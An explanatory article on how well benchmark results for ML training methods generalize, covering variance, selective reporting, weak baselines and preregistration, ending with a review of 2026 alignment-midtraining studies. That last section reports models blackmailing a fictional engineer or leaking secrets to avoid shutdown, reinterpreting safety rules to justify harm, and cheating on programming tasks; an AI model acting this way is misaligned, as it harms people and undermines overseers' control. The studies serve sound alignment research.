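where V is the variance of each term and the residual is the chance variation in single attempts. Reliability is the signal divided by the signal plus the noise, so it runs from 0 to 1.

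The published estimates give a signal of 0.61. The table shows the noise for two ways of spending 135 tasks with one harness.

| Source of noise | Variance | One benchmark, 135 tasks | Nine benchmarks, 15 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model × harness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model × benchmark × harness | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Model × task | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
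| Residual | 3.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The two largest variances hardly matter, because averaging over even 135 tasks nearly eliminates them. Reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.73), or 0.45, with one benchmark and 0.73 with nine. Hardy and colleagues, who allow for uncertainty in the variances, project 0.44 and 0.75 for the same number of tasks.

They also calculated how much unlimited extra tasks would improve the reliability of each of the nine benchmarks on its own. The largest improvement would be 0.097, from 0.572 to 0.669, on a benchmark of airline customer service. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks can't reduce the remaining noise, which comes from differences in how well models work with particular harnesses.

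Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability against results on four other benchmarks. The estimates matched the model rankings on those benchmarks better than plain average scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

The formula treats each new benchmark as a fresh draw from a wide range, but Hardy and colleagues warn that near-duplicates add little. Benchmarks also differ in how well they separate models. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, reduced reliability more than removing any other benchmark. The harness estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses.

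### The same calculation for a training method

Hardy and colleagues rank models, whereas the question about a training method is usually how large its average effect is. The variance formula carries over with the method in place of the model. The difficulty of the benchmark and the general strength of the base model influence both scores, so they largely cancel. What varies is how well the method suits each benchmark, each base model and each combination of the two. If a laboratory runs k benchmarks on each of m base models, the variance of the average effect is

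V(method × benchmark)/k + V(method × base model)/m + (V(method × benchmark × base model) + SE²)/(km)

where SE is the chance error in one effect. If the laboratory trains each base model once, the second term also includes the variation between training runs.

Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for the method × benchmark interaction, 2.5 for method × base model and 2 for the three-way interaction, and the standard error is 2.

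| Test plan | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|
| 20 benchmarks, one base model | 2.7 |
| 100 benchmarks, one base model | 2.5 |
| 5 benchmarks, four base models | 1.9 |
| 20 benchmarks, four base models | 1.5 |

Testing four base models on five benchmarks each gives as many results as testing one model on 20 benchmarks, and it estimates the average much more precisely. However, three more training runs may cost far more than 15 more benchmarks.

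ρ comes from the variance shared by two effects measured on one base model. In the same figures, this method × base model variance is 6.25 out of a total of 23.25, so ρ is 0.27 and the 20 benchmarks count as 3.3 independent ones.

How much of this matters depends on the claim. Hardy and colleagues found that the nine benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), even where they ranked the underlying models poorly (0.148 to 0.841). Similarly, results on 20 benchmarks may show that one fine-tuned model is better than its original while leaving the method's value very uncertain. The method × base model term matters to anyone who plans to apply the method to another model, but an engineer who plans to use that exact fine-tuned model can ignore it.

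### Multilevel models and cluster-robust standard errors

A multilevel model estimates these variances from the data. In its simplest form, the measured effect on benchmark i with base model j is

μ + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, u_j is how much better or worse than average the method works on base model j, w_ij is the further variation between benchmarks, and e_ij is chance error. Extra terms can represent benchmarks or families of benchmarks that several base models share. With only one base model, the data can't separate u_j from μ.

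Cluster-robust standard errors require fewer assumptions because the researcher only has to group results that may be related, such as all those from one base model, without specifying how strongly they correlate. Within each group, the calculation adds up the results' weighted deviations from the overall average and then squares the sum. If a whole group lies above the average, its deviations add up instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows. Miller's correction for related questions on one benchmark uses the same principle.

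Suppose a laboratory tests a method on four base models with 20 benchmarks each, and the average effects for the four models are +5, +1, +4 and −2 points, for an overall average of +2. If the results within each model have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, treating all 80 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.0. Grouping the results by base model, with a correction for having few groups, raises the standard error to 1.6. With four groups, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the average, so it runs from −3.0 to 7.0. Because this interval includes zero, the 80 results don't establish that the method helps on an average base model.

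Grouping by base model accounts for only one kind of dependence. All four models were tested on the same 20 benchmarks, so generalizing to other benchmarks also requires accounting for that overlap, either by grouping the results by benchmark as well or by adding benchmark terms to the multilevel model. Both methods work poorly with only two or three groups, so a laboratory with that few base models would do better to report each model's average separately.

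### A new task or a new study

When results vary at several levels, anyone reporting a prediction interval needs to specify what is new. A reanalysis of 512 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution, covering 17,770 studies and 109,495 effects, shows how much this can matter. Ecologists often measure many effects in one study, just as machine learning researchers run many benchmarks on one model. The reanalysis used a multilevel model to separate variation within studies from variation between them.

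The average effect was statistically significant in 321 of the 512 meta-analyses. When the reanalysis left out variation within studies, the prediction interval excluded zero in 71 of those 321 (22%). A new effect had an estimated 64% chance of exceeding the lower end of the confidence interval for the average when all the variation was included, and a 71% chance when only variation between studies was included. According to the reanalysis, ecologists have underestimated how well their findings generalize because they mixed variation within studies with variation between them.

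That conclusion holds for the average effect in a new study. Predicting a single effect in a new study still requires the wider interval, because effects also vary within studies. Reviewers of the reanalysis, *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions for decoding biological generality in meta-analyses*, also objected that it left out moderators that the original meta-analyses may have used, which could make the intervals too wide or too narrow. They further objected that its intervals rely on the t-distribution, which tends to make them too narrow when the data are unbalanced.

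For a training method, each base model corresponds to a study and each benchmark to an effect within that study. The table shows the share of cases in which the method from the variance example would make performance worse, assuming its average effect is 4 points and ignoring uncertainty in the estimates.

| What is new | Standard deviation of the true effect | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A base model, averaged over many tasks | 2.5 | 5% |
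| A task, on a base model where the average effect is also 4 points | 3.6 | 13% |
| A task on a new base model | 4.4 | 18% |

A hospital that applies the method to its own model for one job, such as summarizing patients' notes, would be in the last row at best, because even that row assumes the job resembles the benchmarks.

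## Selective reporting, weak baselines and lucky winners

The calculations so far assume that published effects are accurate, but published results tend to overstate the true effects. Researchers may not write up failed projects. They may run many benchmarks and report only the ones that went well, or compare a carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned baseline, the model or method it has to beat. They may adjust a method until it does well on the test questions, or train many variants and publish the best score. None of this requires dishonesty. For example, a researcher who looks for bugs only when scores are disappointing is more likely to catch errors that lower the scores than errors that raise them.

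### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Suppose a method has an average effect of zero, helping on half of all tasks and harming the other half. Its measured effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, the same as in the six-benchmark example. A laboratory runs 20 benchmarks and reports the best six. The six largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution average 1.11 standard deviations above the mean, so selection alone will produce a reported gain of about 1.11 × 4.2 = 4.7 points.

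| Benchmarks reported, out of 20 | Expected average effect |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | +7.8 |
| Best 3 | +6.2 |
| Best 6 | +4.7 |
| Best 10 | +3.2 |
| Best 15 | +1.7 |
| All 20 | 0 |

Selection also makes the method look more consistent than it is. The six reported effects would be about 7.8, 5.9, 4.7, 3.9, 3.1 and 2.5 points. If each has a standard error of 1.5 points, the usual formulas give an estimate of 1.3 points for τ, whose true value is 3.9, and a prediction interval of 0.8 to 8.5 points. A reader who calculated that interval would expect the method to help on nearly every new task.

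Repeating the six benchmarks with fresh questions would not expose the problem. Chance error makes up only about 13% of the variance in this example, so the six would still average about 4.1 points. The method does help on those six tasks, and only other benchmarks can show that it doesn't help on average. A published loss is mildly reassuring because the best six of 20 would almost never include an effect of −3, as the original six-benchmark example did.

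Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, prove that asking for more datasets doesn't solve the problem of cherry-picking. If researchers always report the best third of their results, the average reported effect stays about the same as the number of datasets grows, but its apparent standard error shrinks, so a false claim becomes easier to support. Their theorem covers researchers who report up to almost half of their datasets.

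Komiyama and Maehara also built a false claim from real data. On 66 classification datasets, gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression, a simpler method, on average. They picked the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression and obtained a p-value of 0.0026 in its favor. They then imagined an inspector who draws five datasets at random from the same 66 and compares the two averages. The inspector detected the biased choice in 959 of 1,000 trials. Picking the best five of 66 is extreme, and milder selection would be harder to catch. A reader can also correct the p-value without new data, but must know how many datasets the researcher tried, and the correction is so strict that it hides many real improvements.

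### Undertuned baselines

A weak baseline inflates a method's measured gain on every benchmark where it is used. If poor tuning lowers the baseline's score by 4 points on every task, a useless method will seem to add 4 points on each. Adding benchmarks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and that compared its speed with a standard numerical solver's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair only if it used a standard solver that is efficient for the problem and held either accuracy or running time equal, since any solver gets faster if it can be less accurate. By these rules, 60 of the 76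 (79%) had a weak baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine learning method in seven. One method advertised as 1,000 times faster was still 7 times faster than the stronger baseline, so a method first tested against a weak baseline can still be an improvement. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

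Machine learning researchers had an earlier warning from domain generalization, the field that produced Eastwood and colleagues' quantile definition. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite of seven image datasets, each with several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over the training domains, as carefully as methods designed for new domains, and it did about as well as the best of them. They also argued that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings without looking at the target domain. Years of apparent progress had depended partly on who tuned the methods and what data they used to do it.

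The same problem has since appeared in the fine-tuning of language models. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Many papers have proposed improved versions, some with reported gains of 10% or far more. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 such papers and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. They tuned nine variants and plain LoRA separately, on four models and four kinds of task. The best scores of all ten methods were within 1% to 2% of each other, but the best learning rates could differ by a factor of ten, so a rate that suits one method can make another perform badly.

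*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a large gain can appear at one setting. At a very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can still learn at that rate. When each method used its best learning rate, plain LoRA outperformed most of the variants. A paper that tested only the low rate could have reported an 11-point gain with a very small standard error, and anyone who repeated the experiment would have confirmed it.

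Alignment methods have the same problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favors the one people preferred. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with several later methods, trying at least six values of a key parameter and four learning rates for each. After this tuning, every later method did about as well as DPO or worse. But methods that compare the two answers in a pair generally did better than those that score each answer separately.

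### Reinforcement learning against properly measured baselines

For reinforcement learning, the baseline is often the original model, which must also be tested fairly. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than other evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured original. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more reliable ways to extract the answer would have produced the same improvement without training.

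One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8 points. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the original model, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured 64.3%. With the higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points.

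A reader of the post objected that this subtraction mixes two test setups, and that a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. A co-author of the post agreed that testing both models in the same setup would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights had not been released. The size of the published gains is therefore unknown, but the comparison does not show that they are zero.

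*A Sober Look* does test original and trained models in the same setup, averaging over several runs. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to train nine of the models from a small DeepSeek model, and most of the nine showed no significant improvement over it. The clear exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the original model. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already been fine-tuned. For example, Oat-Zero scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the Qwen model it was trained from.

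Part of the disagreement is about formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored answers in two ways, one requiring the right format and one more lenient. Early in training, most of the apparent gain came from formatting. Another 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain. Lenient grading is therefore fairer to the original model and still shows real gains.

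*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 published scores of seven trained models with its own standardized measurements. The biggest gap was for Open-RS3, which had a published score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME and a standardized score of 30.9%. But six of the 14 published scores were lower than the standardized ones. On average, the published scores were 5.2 points above the standardized ones on the 2024 AIME and 0.8 points below them on the other benchmarks. If researchers were only careless, the errors should go both ways on every benchmark. The AIME is short, so luck can inflate a score, and it attracts a lot of attention, so researchers have an incentive to report the inflated score. However, the sample is small, and some of the differences come from different ways of averaging repeated answers.

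Reinforcement learning can also beat a well-tuned baseline. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers, using artificial counting problems. The study searched over 27 training runs for good fine-tuning settings but used an existing GRPO recipe with almost no changes. GRPO still scored 10.9 points higher, 77.8% against 66.9%, and the gap was over 10 points for each of the three seeds. In single runs, rewarding random answers lowered the original model's score from 67.3% to 47.7%, and rewarding format alone lowered it to 63.7%. On harder problems unlike the training data, GRPO's lead was only 3.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5, and many of its answers ran past the length limit. The experiment is good evidence of an in-domain effect on one small model, but the out-of-domain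 effect remains unclear.

### Tuning to public tests

Developers can fit a method to a public test without training on its questions. Each time they check a score and keep the changes that raised it, some information about the test gets into the method. Training directly on an alignment test would be the extreme case.

Testing on a new edition of the same exam can reveal this. In *A Sober Look*, 17 models trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 4.5 points over their original models on the 2024 AIME and 2.4 on the 2025 AIME. Three models account for most of the difference, including LIMR, which gained 10.0 points on the 2024 exam and lost 0.9 on the 2025 one. The 2025 exam's greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the six models listed as fine-tuned on examples gained about as much on it (18.6 points) as on the 2024 exam (19.2). Several of the 17 models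 share a starting model, so they provide less evidence than 17 independent tests would.

Test questions can also leak into a model's pretraining data. When Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems, but none of the 2025 AIME problems. A small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME problems. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, so a method that helps it recall them would seem to improve its mathematical ability.

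The *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* was designed to test for this kind of fitting. Entrants could see the open tasks while they worked, but the organizers released the hidden tasks only after submissions closed. The winning teams in both tracks tried different mixtures of training data and checked each against the open tasks. Some entries that overfitted the open tasks did no better than chance on some hidden ones, and the entries with the highest open-task scores did not win.

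The near-zero correlations between open and hidden scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear, because only the ten best teams in each track on the open tasks went on to the second round. Scores differ less among entries that all did well in the first round, so a correlation would be low even if the open tasks were a fair guide to ability. With about ten entries, the higher of the two correlations, 0.18, is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The entries that fell to chance level are better evidence, since the narrow range of open scores can't explain their drop.

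### Picking the best of many

The highest of many noisy scores is probably too high, even if every score is an unbiased estimate. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a laboratory trains ten equally good variants, and the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring variant will on average score 3.1 points above its true level. If the baseline gets only one attempt, the whole 3.1 points will look like an effect of the method.

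The winner on a public leaderboard comes from a much larger field. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the winning score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, using results for 173 models. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, with repeats allowed within a sample. For each sample, they found the top-scoring model and measured how far its score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess across samples and scaled it down, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500. Subtracting the result lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

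To check the correction, they ranked the models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. For the full benchmarks, they estimated that the winner's score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven benchmarks.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because the previous record was also the highest of many scores, so some of the inflation cancels out in the difference, and because the estimate comes from a later leaderboard with more models. But a rise of half a point is poor evidence that the new leader is better. Xu and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the top 13 models from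 one another.

The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for developers tuning to the benchmark. A private benchmark would remove that tuning but not the winner's curse. A laboratory can avoid the curse by choosing its best variant on one set of questions and reporting that variant's score on another, as Chaudhry did for the fine-tuning baseline.

### Missing results and the tests for them

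Failed projects are the hardest to study because they leave no paper. McGreivy and Hakim looked at a random sample of abstracts from their field. Of the 232 that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. This rate could in principle mean the methods nearly always work.

McGreivy and Hakim therefore compared the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers with 60 papers on a type of neural network that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts reported the comparison of speed or cost. In the second, 8% did, and only 12% of the papers reported it anywhere. They call this evidence rather than proof, but it is hard to think of a reason other than selective reporting for the tenfold difference between the abstracts.

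Medical researchers use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. It shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

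Egger's test turns this into a regression. With y for a study's effect and SE for its standard error, it fits

y/SE = a + b/SE

If small and large studies find the same effect on average, a is zero and b is the effect. If the smaller studies report larger gains, a is positive. A selection model estimates how publication depends on the result. It might assume that journals publish every significant study but only a fraction q of the others. Estimating q together with the average effect and τ corrects the average for the studies that are probably missing.

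Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, applied this idea to models that diagnose brain disorders. Published accuracy in that field falls as the number of patients rises, although more data should make a model better. Saidi and colleagues assumed that teams publish only if accuracy exceeds some threshold, and estimated what accuracy would be with unlimited data. For schizophrenia diagnosed from brain images, they estimated 73% (interval 70% to 81%), which is consistent with the 80% a large study had found. Their estimate for Alzheimer's disease also agreed with a large study. For autism, they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a large study found 75%.

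These methods depend on differences in size between studies. In medicine, each team recruits its own patients, and small trials are noisier and easier to abandon. Developers of a training method use benchmarks whose sizes are already set. The AIME has 30 questions and MMLU has thousands, and the two also differ in subject and difficulty. A method that truly adds 6 points on competition mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge will produce a lopsided funnel plot even when every result is reported.

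The opposite error, missing selective reporting, is just as likely. When most of the variation comes from real differences between tasks, a laboratory that hides its worst results will hide large and small benchmarks alike, and the funnel can stay symmetrical. In the example of the best six out of 20, every standard error was 1.5, so all six points would lie on one horizontal line and Egger's test couldn't be run. Many papers report no standard errors. The usual advice in medicine is to run the test only with at least ten studies, and few papers on training methods report that many benchmarks.

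The number of training runs might be a better measure of size, since researchers do choose it. If papers with one run reported larger gains than papers with ten, selective reporting would be a natural explanation. Too few papers report ten runs to draw the plot today. For now, it is more useful to look for results that the developers could not have selected, such as scores on benchmarks that appeared after the method's release or that another group chose.

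### Fixing the plan in advance

Most of these problems can be fixed fairly directly. A laboratory that names its benchmarks before training and reports every one it runs can't pick the best six afterwards. Equal tuning budgets keep the baseline from being poorly tuned by comparison. They also reduce the winner's curse, because if the method and the baseline both get ten attempts, luck raises both scores by a similar amount. Equal budgets should mean equal effort to find good settings for each method, rather than the same learning rate for both, which was the mistake in many of the LoRA papers.

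Once everyone uses the same fixed list of benchmarks, developers start tuning to it. A sensible compromise is to fix the main list early and add some tasks that the developers have not seen. Tu and colleagues ask for at least one benchmark with no sign of leaked questions, equal numbers of attempts for both models, and at least three seeds. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release the trained weights and the model's answer to every question, which would have settled the dispute over *Spurious Rewards*.

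Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, planned experiments and planned analysis before running the experiments. A registered report is also peer reviewed at that stage. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend both in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. A journal that accepts a registered report promises to publish it whatever the results, so registered reports are the only one of these remedies that directly addresses failed projects. The others improve papers that researchers have already decided to write.

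Before training, Chaudhry registered a prediction that fine-tuning would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it used only problems that the original model sometimes solved. Fine-tuning on those problems scored 2.7 points lower instead, and the paper reports the failed prediction. It also labels the comparisons added after the test results were in, so readers can tell that the 10.9-point gap came from a planned comparison and that the gaps of 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of problems came from later analysis. Even with preregistration, the results cover only one type of counting problem and one base model.

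Some researchers object that developing a method is too exploratory to preregister. Nobody knows in advance which settings will matter, and a surprising failure on one benchmark may suggest the idea that makes the method work. A plan written on the first day would either be useless or stop people from acting on what they learn. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits the development of computational methods.

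They reply that researchers can register the procedure for choosing settings they can't predict, or explore first and then label that work as separate from the test of the final method. The second option seems to answer most of the objection. A laboratory can try anything it likes on its development benchmarks for a year, provided that it then freezes the method and the baseline, writes down which new benchmarks it will run, and reports all of them. It needs to do this only if it wants to claim that the method generalizes. A paper that offers a promising idea with some encouraging scores doesn't need a registered plan, as long as it describes the scores that way.

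## A contested case: training models on documents about good AI behaviour

Alignment midtraining means training a base model on documents about good AI behaviour before fine-tuning. It is meant to influence what a model does in situations that no training example covers, so it is worth little unless it generalizes. Five groups published tests of it between January and September 2026. It removed most of a model's harmful behaviour in some tests, but in others it made no overall difference, or a few contrary examples nearly erased its effect.

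### Why documents might change behaviour

A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it from the internet. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which usually combines fine-tuning on conversations with reinforcement learning. Those conversations can't cover every situation the assistant will meet. In an unfamiliar one, the model may fall back on what it learned from internet text about AIs, much of which describes them deceiving people or seizing power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment.

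The proposed remedy is to add training text in which AIs behave well. Language models write these documents, which look like news articles, textbook chapters or stories instead of conversations with a user. In a typical one, an AI has a chance to deceive its developers, considers it and decides against it.

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied only the text about AI. When this text included synthetic documents, those documents made up about 1% of the total. The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing an AI in a similar situation. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often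 each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is the more informative result, because no training documents matched those questions. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team ran each version only once, and the error bars reflect only changes in the wording and order of the answers. Still, training runs usually differ by a few points, which could hardly explain a 34-point fall. But the textbook questions have the same format and cover the same kinds of temptation as the rest, so the result only shows transfer to similar questions.

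Much of the gain remained after post-training. On the questions with matching documents, and with a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for models trained with the good documents and 34% for those trained without them. Adding the documents only at the end of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, so the method takes little enough compute to try on an existing model. Average performance on seven ability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. The models were too weak for long tasks with software tools, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which most leading developers now use.

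### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, fills both gaps. It compares three versions of a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

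They tested the three versions on tasks that were less and less like the documents. On Tice's own questions, the models trained on good documents did best and those trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The seven chat tests covered matters such as deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. Of the other two, the models trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and those trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On the agentic tests, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

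The chat results depend on which models are compared. The model trained on good documents did at least as well on all seven tests as the model trained without documents, and that comparison alone could have been reported as a broad success. But the model trained on bad documents also did at least as well as the one trained without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. The original study contained a hint of this, since its model trained on bad documents also chose fewer bad actions after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text.

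### Documents that explain the reasons

The two studies published in May used documents of a different kind. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that examples of good behaviour rarely show the reason for it. For instance, a model fine-tuned on conversations favouring cream cheese over Brie might learn to value cheap things, American things, or merely cream cheese. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents discussing a different model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. The first specification explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the second by loyalty to America. After identical fine-tuning on cheese, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

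They then tried the method on agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios in which a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification gave advice on self-preservation and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, unlike the long tasks in the test. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, averaged over four training seeds.

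| Model | Neither step | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues emphasize the drops in the rate from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%, which combine the effects of the documents and the fine-tuning. The documents account for 43 points in one model and 7 in the other. With more fine-tuning data, the advantage on Qwen3 disappeared, because fine-tuning on written-out reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without documents. The documents may add little once there is enough fine-tuning, or the test may be too easy to show what they add. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the documents helped a great deal, and models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to do equally well.

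Explaining the rules also helped. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when the specification only listed rules, in 12% when it listed more detailed rules, and in 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

Three days later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, described how Anthropic had dealt with the same misbehaviour in its own models. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that safety training, which was almost entirely chat, had left a gap in situations where the model acted on its own with software tools. As evidence, they noted that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The effects of safety training seemed to be tied partly to the character called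 Claude, and elsewhere the model fell back on its older expectations about AIs.

The researchers trained base models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. With a large, carefully built set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories centred on blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Just 14 million tokens of stories gave a significant improvement, and adding 30 million tokens of stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour rates by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Adding more documents kept helping up to about 350 million tokens, although the smaller sets also differed somewhat in content.

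Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as conversations. Models that answered open-ended questions about the constitution's values more faithfully also blackmailed less, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

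The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. The team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and trained them all in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on the misalignment scenarios, on questions about the constitution and on an automated audit, in which another model probes for many kinds of misbehaviour. The rewards were very different from those in OpenAI's experiment, which seemed to find the opposite. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to the documents.

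Kutasov and colleagues call the blackmail scenarios held-out because no training document resembled them. The stricter standard requires that a held-out benchmark play no part in developing the method. The scenarios don't meet that standard, because the team used scores on them to choose between datasets. The audit comes closer to meeting it.

### Training on the test and training on advice

In an experiment that bears directly on how to interpret benchmark scores, the same team tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of chat-format examples. They measured the average rate of harmful actions in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

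| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these conversations look much less like the test. Training on them matched the result of training on the test-like data with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. On the automated audit, training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like situations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed,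 but in situations very different from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

Anyone who saw only the results on the three scenarios would have judged the two methods equally good. Kutasov and colleagues regard training on the test as risky because it stops the model from failing the test without fixing much of the underlying problem.

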